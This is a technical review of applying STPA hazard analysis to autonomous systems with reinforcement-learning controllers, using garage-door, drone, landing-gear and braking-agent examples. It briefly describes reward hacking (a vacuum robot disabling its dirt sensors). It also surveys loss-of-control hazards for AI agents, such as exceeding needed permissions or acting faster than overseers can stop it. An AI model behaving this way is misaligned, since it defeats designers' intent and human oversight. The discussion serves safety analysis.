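# Applying STPA hazard analysis to autonomous systems with reinforcement-learning controllers

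## STPA, reinforcement learning and the three obstacles

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, preferably before they build it. The analyst examines the commands that pass between parts of the system, such as a pilot's order to an autopilot or the autopilot's order to a rudder, and identifies the conditions under which each would be dangerous. Engineers use STPA in transport, energy and defence (Qi, Dong and colleagues, *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023).

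Reinforcement learning (RL) produces a controller without anyone writing down its rules. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes until the rewards are high. RL programs have beaten people at Go and in simulated air combat, and aerospace researchers want them to fly real aircraft.

STPA was developed for controllers whose logic someone had written or could at least explain. An RL controller learns its logic, which is hard to explain afterwards. Whether STPA suits learning controllers was already an open question in 2018, when a team from the manufacturer Honeywell and the research institute SRI International tried it on a future cockpit for NASA. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, by Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, described three obstacles: an analyst who leaves out the system's architecture may miss hazards, authority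 becomes hard to follow when several controllers are intelligent, and the results depend on who does the analysis.

### Accidents as failures of control

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of how accidents happen that the engineer Nancy Leveson set out in a 2012 book. In older methods, an engineer divides the system into components, then either estimates how often each one fails and combines the figures, or draws a chain of events in which one failure causes the next. These methods assume that components behave the same way together as they do apart and do not feed back on one another, which was close enough to true for electromechanical machines. In their practical handbook on STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that software has made these assumptions much less accurate, and they collect accidents in which it is hard to say what failed.

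The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. A less costly case occurred on Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device therefore disabled the cars while the ferries carried them, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

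STAMP treats cases like these as failures of control. Something that should have kept the system's behaviour within safe limits, such as a computer, a pilot, a maintenance rule or a regulator, did not. Broken parts still count as possible causes. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and more, with less time and money. That is a strong claim from two of the method's developers, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence instead of giving detailed references.

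The basic unit of a STAMP model is the control loop, in which a controller sends commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a process model, which is whatever it represents about the process (for example, that the car is in Park or the runway is empty), and a control algorithm, which uses the process model to choose commands. The controller can be a person or a machine. A pilot has a mental model of the aircraft, plus procedures and habits for acting on it. In a conventional automatic controller, the process model might be some form of estimation and the control algorithm any traditional controller design, according to Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022).

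Control loops are stacked on top of each other. Air traffic controllers direct pilots, pilots direct the automation, and the automation moves the control surfaces, so most controllers are also the controlled process of a controller above them. A diagram of these loops is called a control structure. Command arrows point down, feedback arrows point up, and controllers with more authority appear higher on the page. A higher position does not guarantee obedience, since a pilot may refuse an instruction for good reason.

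### The four steps, with a garage door

In an electric garage door, an opener unit drives the motor, a wall button starts it, and a light beam crosses the doorway near the floor to detect anything in the way.

The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis. The owner wants to avoid two losses, injury to a person and damage to a car. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions. This example needs only one hazard, which is that the door presses on a person or a vehicle. "The motor fails" is not a hazard, because it concerns a single part and is a possible cause of a hazard. "A child runs under the door" is not a hazard either, because the designer cannot control it. The analyst then restates the hazard as a safety constraint, that the door must not press on a person or a vehicle.

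In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. The user is at the top and presses the button. The opener is in the middle and can give the commands Open, Close and Reverse. The door is at the bottom. The opener receives the door's position and the state of the beam as feedback. Leveson and Thomas recommend deriving feedback from responsibilities. If the opener is responsible for keeping the door from closing on a car, its process model has to include whether the doorway is clear, so it needs a signal with that information.

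The third step is to look for the four types of unsafe control action (UCA), a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context.

| Type of unsafe control action | Garage-door example |
|---|---|
| Not given when safety requires it | The opener does not give Reverse when the door meets an obstruction |
| Given when it leads to a hazard | The opener gives Close while a car stands in the doorway |
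| Given too early, too late or out of order | The opener gives Reverse several seconds after the door has met an obstruction |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The opener keeps applying Close after the door has met an obstruction |

John Thomas, Leveson's co-author, defined a well-formed UCA as having four parts: the controller, the type, the control action and the context. Alves and colleagues adopt this definition. In the second example, the parts are "the opener", "gives", "Close" and "while a car stands in the doorway". (The 2018 handbook adds a fifth part, a reference to the hazard.) This structure is regular enough for an analyst to lay out the possible contexts in a formal table. The context matters most, because a command that was dangerous in every context would never have got into the design. The context must also describe the real state of the world, so "while the opener's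 process model wrongly shows a clear doorway" belongs in the next step, as an explanation.

STPA is a worst-case method, so a safeguard does not remove a UCA from the list. A rubber edge that reverses the door on contact may well save the car, but the designer would still prefer that the opener not give Close. Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", with subtypes for commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. This completeness applies only to the set of types, and no proof shows that the analyst has thought of every context.

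The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a UCA might occur or why a safe command might not take effect. An opener might give Close with a car in the doorway because its circuit has failed, its control algorithm is wrong, another controller has sent it a bad instruction, or its process model does not match the world. The last cause is often the most instructive. Suppose the car has stopped with its wheels on either side of the beam and its body above it. The beam is unbroken, so the process model shows a clear doorway, and the door comes down on the roof even though every component is working. A safe command can also fail on its way to the process, as when the opener gives Reverse but a relay sticks and the motor keeps driving the door down.

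Leveson and Thomas work through a real counterpart, an airliner's automatic brake. While the anti-skid function pulses the brakes, the measured wheel speed may momentarily drop to zero. The brake controller then registers that the aircraft has stopped and does not brake during the landing roll. An analyst can find this scenario by asking what the controller must represent incorrectly for the unsafe command to make sense. The template for such a scenario in Thomas (2020), *Introduction to STPA*, begins "Controller incorrectly believes X because".

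### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

In RL the controller is called an agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets a reward, which is a number and may be negative. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy towards the one that earns the most reward in the long run. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, who adapt STPA to such agents in *RL-STPA* (2026), write the objective in its usual form:

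$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

Here π is a policy, π* is the best policy, rₜ is the reward at time step t, and E is the expected value, which is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the discount factor γ as a number from 0 up to but not including 1. It makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the agent takes twenty steps a second, a penalty five seconds away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Tasks with a fixed end can use a simpler version without discounting, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents as a case of the general principle of maximising expected utility.

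The agent finds good actions by trial and error. It mostly takes the action that has looked best so far, but it also has to try others, because actions that earn poor rewards at first sometimes lead to a large one later. In a common scheme that Alves and colleagues describe, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best known action otherwise. Learning is offline if it stops before deployment and online if it continues afterwards. During online learning, an exploratory action can put the real system in an unsafe state.

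Training takes thousands to millions of interactions, so engineers usually run it in simulation, where a crash does no damage and many robots can practise at once, faster than real time. Problems appear on deployment because a simulator is only an approximation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains that a policy can score very well in a simulator by exploiting its inaccuracies. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) attributes the gap between simulation and reality partly to sensor noise and to actuator delays, which most simulators ignore by assuming that an action takes effect at once. If the garage-door opener were trained with a simulated motor that reverses instantly, the agent could learn to reverse the door a finger's breadth above a car roof. A real motor takes longer to reverse, so the door would hit the car.

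The objective is also an average, which matters for safety because frequent small rewards can outweigh a rare accident. Suppose closing the door briskly earns an extra 0.1 of reward each time, but strikes a car once in 100,000 closings, at a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty is only 0.01 per closing, so the best policy by this measure closes briskly. A penalty above 10,000 would make brisk closing the worse choice, but somebody has to choose that number, and the agent has to meet the rare event often enough in training to learn from it. An STPA analyst would list the UCA whatever its frequency.

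### Two loops side by side

The control loop in STPA and the agent-environment loop in RL correspond only in part. In both, one component sends signals to a process and gets information back, and much of the appeal of STPA for RL comes from this resemblance.

| STPA loop | RL loop | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled process | Environment | Closely, except that in training the environment is usually a simulator |
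| Feedback | Observation | Closely |
| Command | Action | In part: an action may be a small adjustment, repeated many times a second |
| Control algorithm | Policy | Same job, but the policy is a mass of network weights with no written rules |
| Process model | No required part | Whatever the policy represents about the process is spread through its weights |
| No part of the operating loop | Reward | The reward shapes the policy in training; a finished policy can run without it |

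Reward is the most likely source of confusion because it arrives with the observation and looks like feedback. But it expresses the designer's evaluation of what happened, and the agent no longer needs it once offline training is over. Reward belongs to the process that produces the controller, and Qi and colleagues point out that standard STPA practice leaves this process out.

The missing control algorithm causes trouble in the fourth step. Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to check whether a specified algorithm has a flawed implementation, whether the specification is itself flawed, and whether changes over time have made it inadequate. The first two checks require a specification. A policy's nearest equivalent is the reward function, which defines what to score but not how to act. Alves and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is supposed to clean until its sensors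 detect no more dirt, but might switch the sensors off instead. This is reward hacking, where an agent collects a high reward by a route its designers did not intend. It can happen even if the engineers coded everything correctly, and the policy has no line of code they could fix.

Engineers gave the brake controller a variable for whether the aircraft has stopped, and asking what would set that variable wrongly exposed the autobrake scenario. A policy need not have such a variable, and without one the analyst cannot ask that question. Some RL agents do learn a separate model of their environment, but *Reinforcement Learning* treats this as optional, and the agent learns the model from stored experience, so an engineer cannot simply look it up in the design.

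Although STPA has arguably never needed a readable process model, a reinforcement-learning policy is harder to examine than a simple industrial controller or a human pilot. The handbook treats even the industrial controller's three tuning constants as representing assumptions about how the process behaves, and engineers can easily inspect those constants. STPA has also dealt with human controllers from the start, and Alves and colleagues mention an extension devoted to their mental models. Engineers can't inspect a pilot's mental model directly, but a pilot can answer questions and has followed a known syllabus. Engineers have neither kind of access to a policy, but they can run it in simulation as often as they like, which they can't do with a pilot. This suggests that scenarios for a policy will have to come largely from experiments, whereas those for conventional controllers come largely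 from reading the design.

Senczyszyn and colleagues also see a problem in the third step. They argue that the agent's logic is distributed across a network, so it is difficult to isolate the decision behind any one control action, and that a naive analysis would have to cover every combination of state and action, which is intractable when both vary continuously. They are right about the size of the task, but an engineer can still record the commands that an RL garage-door opener sends to its motor. Those commands may be motor power levels, updated twenty times a second, with no signal that means Close. The analyst then has to rewrite "gives Close while a car stands in the doorway" as "drives the door downward while a car stands in the doorway", which describes behaviour over a period of time. The analyst must also infer "stopped too soon" and "applied too long" from a series of numbers.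 The first step needs no such translation, because losses and hazards concern the whole system and do not depend on how the controller was built.

### The three obstacles of 2018

The NASA report covers increasingly autonomous systems. Rushby, who co-wrote it, explains in the slides *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that American aviation uses the term for systems that assist in flight using machine learning and other advanced AI but are not fully autonomous. The typical case is an airliner with one pilot, where the machine takes over much of what a second pilot used to do. Alves and colleagues tried STPA on one task in such a cockpit, lowering the landing gear, and then discussed where the method fell short.

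Their first concern was that most published examples of STPA show the system at a single level, with one automated controller in charge of one or more processes. The flying part of an autonomous aircraft has several components that together read sensors, compute the aircraft's status and command actuators. If the analyst treats them as a single controller, the resulting list of hazards may be inadequate, because the architecture can introduce hazards and can also break causal chains that would otherwise lead to one. The team proposed tying the elements of STPA to the system's architecture so that analysts could use existing models of how components fail.

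Authority becomes an obstacle when more than one controller is intelligent. Alves and colleagues wrote that analysts had so far applied STPA only to systems with one human and one "not so intelligent" automated controller. A learning controller builds its own model of the situation, which may differ widely from the pilot's. If the pilot works the landing gear by hand because of a suspected sensor failure, the controller should query this before sending opposing commands. If the pilot is incapacitated or means harm, it should override the pilot. Authority thus depends on the circumstances, and the team found no guidance in STPA for including time sequence and similar context in the control loop. They may have slightly overstated this gap, since the handbook by Leveson and Thomas, published two months earlier, shows several controllers sharing one process and warns of conflicting commands.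 However, its diagrams show authority by fixed position on the page, so they cannot show it shifting when a pilot is incapacitated.

The last obstacle is STPA's dependence on the analyst. The original method lists steps but gives no detailed procedure for carrying them out, so the result depends on the analyst's skill, knowledge and judgement. Alves and colleagues called this "a major hurdle". A control structure for a cockpit shared by people and learning machines could have hundreds of components, and analysing it by hand is slow and error-prone. They recommended automating most of the analysis. They also wanted analysts to write down each component's functional logic and its assumptions about the others, which should leave less to personal judgement and produce fewer spurious UCAs. This second recommendation is hard to apply to an RL agent because nobody has written the control algorithm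 that would contain its functional logic.

The three obstacles are not specific to RL. The report covers intelligent controllers that learn, of which RL agents are one kind, and its chapter on verification also discusses supervised and unsupervised learning. Despite these obstacles, the team judged STPA, with more guidance and some extensions, "the most appropriate method" for analysing the hazards of such a cockpit. That judgement deserves some weight because the team had just listed the method's shortcomings, but it rests on a single demonstration that they described as not exhaustive, and they did not try another method on the same task.

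## Defining hazards and choosing the level of architectural detail

STPA starts from what people stand to lose. Leveson and Thomas advise the analyst to list the stakeholders, ask what each one values and restate each value as a loss. A loss can be a death, a failed mission, a leak of sensitive data or a damaged reputation. The description of a loss must not mention a component or a cause, so "brake failure" and "human error" do not qualify.

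Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied this step to an insulin pump in which an RL agent sets the dose without a person in the loop. The lead author met two RL researchers every month for eight months, and the team identified four losses: death or injury of the patient, lower quality of life (comfort and autonomy), lost efficiency and lost money. STPA keeps these losses separate and lets the stakeholders rank them, whereas a reward function would have to combine all four in a single number. Every later finding traces back to one or more losses, so the analyst can rank the findings in the same order.

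### The criteria for a hazard

A hazard comes one step before a loss and lies inside the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas suggest drawing that boundary around whatever the designers can at least partly control. At a nuclear power station, wind direction and the distance to the nearest city affect how much harm a release of radioactive material does. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have had no say over the distance to the city, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard.

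The garage door example introduced two of the three criteria for a hazard: it must be a state of the whole system, and it must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is therefore in a hazardous state even if the wind blows the gas away from the town. The third criterion is that the designers want to prevent the state altogether. Being in flight is not a hazard for an aircraft, even though it can lead to a crash, because aircraft are designed to fly.

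Senczyszyn and colleagues defined hazards for a delivery drone that an RL policy flies through a forest. Their first hazard, in the top row of this table, meets all three criteria. The other rows are invented examples of mistakes an analyst could make when defining hazards for the same drone.

| Candidate hazard | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The drone violates minimum separation from obstacles | Correct: a state of the whole drone that can end in a collision and that the drone never needs to enter |
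| The laser scanner returns no signal | Incorrect: a component fault, and so a possible cause of the hazard |
| A gust crosses the drone's path | Incorrect: a condition of the environment |
| The drone is flying among trees | Incorrect: the drone has to do this to make its delivery |
| The drone is in an unsafe position | Incorrect: the hazard is supposed to define what "unsafe" means |

The laser-scanner wording narrows the analysis badly, though engineers used to older methods are tempted to use it. An analyst who starts from that wording will look for scanner faults and may never ask whether the policy flies too close to trees when the scanner works perfectly.

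Senczyszyn and colleagues set the minimum separation at 0.25 metres. With this threshold, an engineer can search a simulator's log for every moment when the drone's separation fell below it. Another hazard on their list, that the drone fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre, is harder to check this way because it doesn't define how much is excessive.

The matching safety constraint is that the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The analyst can add a fallback constraint that if the drone comes too close, the system must detect this and prevent a collision. Neither constraint mentions a particular collision-avoidance device, because choosing one so early could rule out better solutions. Leveson and Thomas also recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. A longer list is hard to review, and gaps in it are hard to spot.

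### How architecture creates and removes causes

It is sensible to keep hazards abstract in the first step, but Alves and colleagues were concerned about analysts who stay abstract in later steps, as in the single-level examples that dominate the literature. For instance, *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) describes an analysis of a fully automated vehicle at the car-parts manufacturer Continental and leaves finer levels, such as software, to future work. Yet the way engineers connect the parts of an autonomous function can create or remove a way for an accident to happen.

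A connection between components can let a failure disable the system meant to handle its effects, as happened with smoke removal on an aircraft. The manufacturer of some lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. An environmental control system was supposed to open valves and clear the smoke. Leveson and Thomas recount that the same battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move and the smoke had no effective way out. A diagram with one box for smoke removal and one arrow to the valves would not show that a battery malfunction could disable them.

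Alves and colleagues reviewed several aircraft incidents that they believed the architecture should have prevented. They attributed these largely to missing requirements, such as a requirement that redundant computers compare their inputs. Without that comparison, a faulty sensor can send different values to different computers, and each computer then works correctly on the values it receives.

Architectural detail can also rule out a causal scenario. Suppose an abstract diagram shows a single altitude signal going into an autopilot. The analyst writes a scenario in which a sensor fails, the autopilot's process model contains the wrong altitude, and the aircraft descends into a hill. If the real design has three independent sensors and uses the middle value, a single sensor failure does not have that effect, and engineers will spend time on a problem the design already solves. Adding the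 sensors to the diagram removes this scenario, but the unsafe command stays on the list.

By the criteria above, "the aircraft comes too close to terrain" is a hazard whatever computers are on board. The architecture mainly changes the set of unsafe commands and the reasons for them. Alves and colleagues present the obstacle as a problem of determining hazards, but it mostly affects the second, third and fourth steps. Some architectural decisions do add hazards. Choosing lithium-ion batteries, for example, introduces a new state of the whole aircraft, smoke in the cabin, which the analyst then has to go back and add to the list.

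### Starting abstract and zooming in

Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to begin with an abstract control structure and refine it one level at a time. The first version needs only one controller, one command and one controlled process, so an analyst can start before anyone has designed the architecture, and the results can influence the design.

The main example starts from the hazard that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. The analyst identifies what must be controlled to prevent this, namely deceleration, acceleration and steering, and derives ten sub-hazards from them. One is that the aircraft decelerates too little after landing. The matching constraint is that the aircraft must begin decelerating within a certain time of landing and reach a certain rate of deceleration, with both figures still to be determined.

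The analyst then looks for subsystems that could enforce the constraint, such as wheel brakes and reverse thrust, and examines the brakes in more detail. At this level, the flight crew shares control of the brakes with an electronic control unit, which has its own responsibilities, such as pulsing the brakes in a skid. The next level divides the unit into an autobrake controller and a hydraulic controller. Each new level adds commands that the analyst can check for the four types of unsafe control action.

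This answers much of the objection, and Alves and colleagues accept much of it. They propose judging a component such as an image classifier by tracing the effects of its errors up through the control structure to the hazards. They complain that Leveson's book does not fully define how to refine an architecture, and they had proposed additional steps in separate research for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

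A control structure models functions, and Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not usually capture physical relationships such as the distance between components or the spread of fire. Refinement may not fix this, since the batteries and the smoke valves could be far apart in even a very detailed diagram. An analyst could still find the connection in the fourth step by asking why a command to open the valves might have no effect, but would need some knowledge of the wiring.

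More detail also means more work. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, cites two analyses of the same lane-centring system for cars. In the first, analysts used HAZOP, an older method that combines each function with guidewords such as "more than intended". They applied seven guidewords to 24 functions, which gave 168 combinations, and identified 113 hazardous malfunctions. The second analysis used STPA and produced more than 1,000 causal factors. Malfunctions and causal factors are different things, so comparing the totals does not show which method is more thorough, but somebody has to read and act on every causal factor.

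With an RL controller, the analyst can stop refining the architecture early. A conventional autopilot divides into modules for perception, path planning and motor control, which engineers can verify one by one. Senczyszyn and colleagues contrast this with a policy that maps observations directly to actions, which has no internal commands between smaller controllers for the analyst to examine. They therefore divide the drone's mission into phases rather than its controller into parts. Engineers who are still choosing a design can instead restrict RL to one function and keep conventional modules around it. This gives the analyst more commands to examine but may sacrifice some of the performance that makes end-to-end learning attractive.

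### The landing-gear study

The landing-gear analysis by Alves and colleagues was part of NASA's Assurance Reasoning for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (ARIAS) project. In a cockpit with two pilots, the one who is not flying lowers the gear after checking the aircraft's status, the clearance from air traffic control and the flying pilot's instructions. The ARIAS team gave this job to an autonomous copilot and analysed its command to lower or raise the gear.

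The team's losses, which it calls accidents, range from the aircraft crashing or catching fire on landing to a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing, climb away and try again. A go-around is a normal and safe manoeuvre, but it delays the flight, and repeated delays can harm an airline's reputation. The team therefore counted it as a loss and gave every loss a severity rating. This was sensible for a learning copilot, because an analyst who listed only crashes would have no objection to one that went around whenever it was in doubt, which no airline would accept.

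One listed hazard is "Landing gear not deployed before touch down". The team linked it to both losses. If the pilots don't know the gear is up, the aircraft may crash, and if they notice in time, they go around. By the criteria above, the wording has two weaknesses. It names a component, the landing gear, and it doesn't strictly cover the go-around, because an aircraft that goes around has not touched down. The state that leads to a go-around is being on final approach with the gear still up. The difference matters in practice because there is still time to act on final approach.

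For the second step, the team drew two control structures. One shows the flight itself, with the pilot and copilot as controllers, along with the sensors, actuators, aircraft and its environment. The other shows management, including the aircraft's operator and crew training. The team based the commands and feedback on an earlier study of pilots' tasks.

In the flight diagram, the pilot and the copilot have separate connections even where they do the same thing. The pilot lowers the gear by pressing a button, whereas the copilot sends a message over a network. They also learn of changes in status or procedure by different routes, so one may have information that the other lacks. They may then assess the situation differently and handle the aircraft in conflicting ways, even giving opposing gear commands. A later section discusses this problem of authority. Leveson and Thomas suggest simplifying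 the diagram at first by grouping the pilots into a single "flight crew". That does little harm when both pilots are human, but here it would have hidden one of the main risks of replacing a pilot with a machine. This example supports the team's argument about architecture better than its general discussion does.

The unsafe control action that the team examines most closely is "IA does not command landing gear deployment until aircraft touch down", where IA (increasingly autonomous) stands for the copilot. It could count as a command not given or as one given too late, since the copilot may or may not lower the gear once the aircraft is on the runway. Beneath it the team built a tree of causes, in which each level helps to explain the one above:

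- The copilot's training has taught it to lower the gear only under certain conditions, which involve the aircraft's mode and its sensor readings.
  - The sensors have failed.
    - Nobody tested the sensors' reliability properly, and the copilot's training did not cover sensor failures.

Alves and colleagues recommend trees over the usual STPA tables because a tree makes it easier to trace an unsafe command to its hazards and losses, and to see where the same hazards and losses recur. An analyst can also use a tree to collect every unsafe command that leads to a given hazard. The more important result may be that the deepest causes in this branch are decisions people made during testing and training, before the flight. Neither the pilot nor the copilot could correct them on the approach.

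Much about the copilot stayed vague because nobody had built it. The team could describe precisely how people, aircraft and environment interact today, but had only a general concept of how the copilot would communicate with any of them. The report describes how it would acquire its skills only as "some sort of off-line knowledge ingestion or online learning". The tree mentions a set of conditions for lowering the gear but does not specify them. The unsafe control action refers to the copilot as a whole, so the analyst cannot tell whether the problem is in its perception, planning or communication. The analysis is therefore an example of the first obstacle and does not overcome it.

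The team regarded this vagueness as natural this early and wanted analysts to fill in the details as the design progressed. That would work for a copilot with written rules, but for an RL policy, no document would list the conditions at the top of the tree even once the design was finished, so engineers would have to find them by experiment.

### When no one can see the whole system

Analysing a component in more detail requires access to its design. A carmaker may buy its sensor system from one company, which buys the vision software from another, and each treats its design as a trade secret. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) investigated how this arrangement affects STPA in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*.

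The researchers compared the main guidelines for using STPA in cars. Between January and March 2023, they also interviewed 14 safety experts for one to two hours each. The experts had an average of 15 years in the industry, including 12 years in safety. They all watched the same recorded explanations and answered the same questions, some of which were about whether the researchers' assumptions were correct.

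| Statement | Experts who agreed, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Carmakers and suppliers do not share all technical details | 12 |
| A supplier's analysis should cover only the subsystem it is responsible for | 11 |
| A subsystem supplier does not receive the definition of the whole vehicle function | 12 |
| Suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios | 8 |
| A subsystem supplier sees only the information relevant to its own part | 11 |

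A supplier that does not know the whole function or where the car will drive cannot identify hazards, so it cannot complete the first step of STPA. It also cannot draw the full control structure. Nouri and colleagues found two more problems in the literature. First, STPA and the car industry's safety standards use different terms for the same things. Second, when an analyst refines the control structure as Leveson and Thomas recommend, the detailed blocks replace the abstract ones, which leaves one large flat diagram. A carmaker then has no systematic way to trace its own findings to those of a supplier. Some guidance avoids the issue by recommending STPA only for the whole vehicle and older methods for subsystems.

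Nouri and colleagues propose keeping the levels separate. The carmaker performs STPA on the whole vehicle function and treats the automated driving system as a closed box. The resulting requirements pass to a supplier at the next level, which performs a reduced version called Sub-STPA. The supplier starts from these requirements instead of identifying losses and hazards. It draws only its own subsystem and represents everything outside as a single controlled process that provides inputs and receives outputs. The third and fourth steps of STPA are unchanged and produce requirements for the level below. For a camera-based object detector, this reduces the control structure from eight elements to two, which Nouri and colleagues equate to about a quarter of the effort.

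The researchers showed the experts both methods without revealing which was their own, and asked which one a supplier of such a detector should use. Eleven of the 14 chose Sub-STPA. The blind presentation makes this preference more credible, but the experts had only seen Sub-STPA explained on a hypothetical example. Nobody had used it in a real project or compared the causes that each method finds. All the experts came from Swedish industry, although many had worked with companies elsewhere. The interviews are therefore better evidence that the problem exists than that Sub-STPA solves it.

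Sub-STPA also brings back the difficulty that Alves and colleagues described. If one company had supplied the smoke valves and another the power unit, each could have met all its own requirements. Only an analyst at the level above could have noticed that a battery malfunction would disable both the battery and the defence against its smoke. If that analyst misses the connection, no supplier receives a requirement about it, however thorough the lower-level analyses are. The carmaker may also know little about how a supplier trained a learned component.

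### Hazards without a physical threshold

A hazard for a drone can be defined by its distance from a tree, but no physical quantity marks the point at which a general-purpose AI system becomes hazardous, and Rismani and colleagues note that people disagree about which of its outcomes are acceptable. In 2025 and 2026, analysts have mostly defined hazards for such systems in terms of information, permissions and oversight. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists 18 hazards for an agent based on a large language model, beginning with the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that monitors chats for an intelligence service, and name one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, an unidentified bombing threat.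 In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) restrict themselves to a calendar agent because they consider general-purpose agents too broad for precise safety requirements. They define losses as violations of what the people affected value, so a user's wish for privacy gives the loss "leakage of private information". They then look for behaviour that would cause each loss, such as putting private details in an email. The longest list with full wording is in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, where Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) define eight hazards for AI agents that write code inside the company developing them. One is that an agent has more permissions than its task requires, and another is that it works faster than its overseers can detect and stop a problem. The second comes close to having a threshold,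 since engineers can measure both how fast the agent works and how long its overseers take to respond. A third, that safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities, is much harder to check because somebody first has to establish what the model can do.

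## Including training in the control structure

After defining the hazards, the analyst draws the control structure and has to choose where it starts. Most published analyses start with the deployed system. This leaves out many of the important decisions that shape an RL controller, which engineers make earlier, when they set the reward, build the simulator, choose the training scenarios and design the network.

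In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to stop a simulated car for pedestrians. Every tenth of a second, the agent receives the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position, and chooses strong, medium, weak or no braking. A control structure of the deployed car would contain little more than sensors, the agent, the brakes and the car. An analyst can use it to write the unsafe control action "the agent does not brake while a pedestrian is crossing ahead" and to look for faults in the sensors and brakes. If both work, the remaining explanation is that the policy is wrong, but the diagram contains nothing that helps explain why.

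The training set-up suggests several reasons. The simulated pedestrians crossed at 2 to 4 metres per second, but people usually walk at about 1.4, so the agent was never trained on anyone crossing at an ordinary pace. The network's input covers only five time steps, so the policy cannot respond to anything a pedestrian did more than half a second ago. The simulator also counted a collision and ended the episode as soon as the car came within 3 metres of a crossing pedestrian. Within that distance, the agent was trained only with pedestrians who stayed on the pavement, for whom the right action is to drive on. A real car that ended up 2 metres from somebody in the road might therefore release its brakes.

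The reward raises another question. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

$$r_t = -(\alpha d^2 + \beta)\,\Delta v \;-\; (\eta v^2 + \lambda)\,c$$

Here d is the distance to the pedestrian along the road, Δv is the speed the car loses in the time step, v is its speed, and c is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. The first term discourages braking too early. The second penalises collisions, and includes the speed so that the agent will still slow down when it cannot avoid one. Chae and colleagues set α to 0.001, β to 0.1, η to 0.01 and λ to 100. With these weights, the collision penalty is 102.8 at 60 km/h and 100.1 at 10 km/h, although the faster collision is far more likely to kill. Once the car is down to 5 metres per second, slowing by one more metre per second adds at least 0.1 to the braking penalty and reduces the collision penalty by only 0.09, so the agent has no incentive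 to brake further before a collision it cannot avoid.

These are possible causes of an accident, and the tests did not expose them. The agent avoided every simulated collision when it had more than 1.5 seconds of warning, in 10,000 trials at each warning time. An analyst can find all of these causes by reading the training set-up, but one who has only a diagram of the deployed car has no reason to look there.

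### The survey by Qi and colleagues

Qi and colleagues checked how often analysts include development. They searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP together with machine learning, learning-enabled systems, or robotics and autonomous systems, and found 144 papers. They discarded those that mentioned STPA only in passing, which left 59, and then removed duplicates and papers that did not really combine STPA with learning, which left 31. Of these, 29 modelled only operation. The other two, both about the safety and security of autonomous vehicles, also modelled development.

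The survey's search terms did not include "reinforcement learning", and its 31 papers cover systems as different as ships, cranes and a smart television. The survey therefore describes the use of STPA on autonomous and learning systems in general and contains little about RL in particular.

Qi and colleagues point out two gaps. First, the analyses leave out the development process, even though a learned component's failure may originate in its data, training or design, and observing the component in operation can't reveal that cause. Second, all 31 papers treat the learned component as a single unit. Qi and colleagues argue that an analyst who can trace a fault to a particular layer of the network has a better chance of fixing it.

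### DeepSTPA and the braking agent

Qi and colleagues designed an extension called DeepSTPA to fill both gaps, and demonstrated it on the braking agent. They began, as in ordinary STPA, by listing the losses: damage to the car, damage to things around it, and injury to people.

The main change is in the second step, where the control structure grows in two directions. Along one axis, it follows the agent from development into use:

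| Stage | What the developers control |
|---|---|
| Environment preparation | The reward function and the simulated scenarios |
| Training | The network's design, its settings, how much the agent explores, and the memory of past experience from which it learns |
| Evaluation | The test plan, and the tests in simulation or in a real environment |
| Deployment | The installation of the trained model in the car |

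Feedback also runs from later stages to earlier ones, so an analyst who finds a problem in the deployed car can trace it back to a decision about the reward. DeepSTPA also represents the inside of the braking agent's network. The agent is a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward of each possible action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. The diagram shows the inputs passing through hidden layers to an output layer that selects the action.

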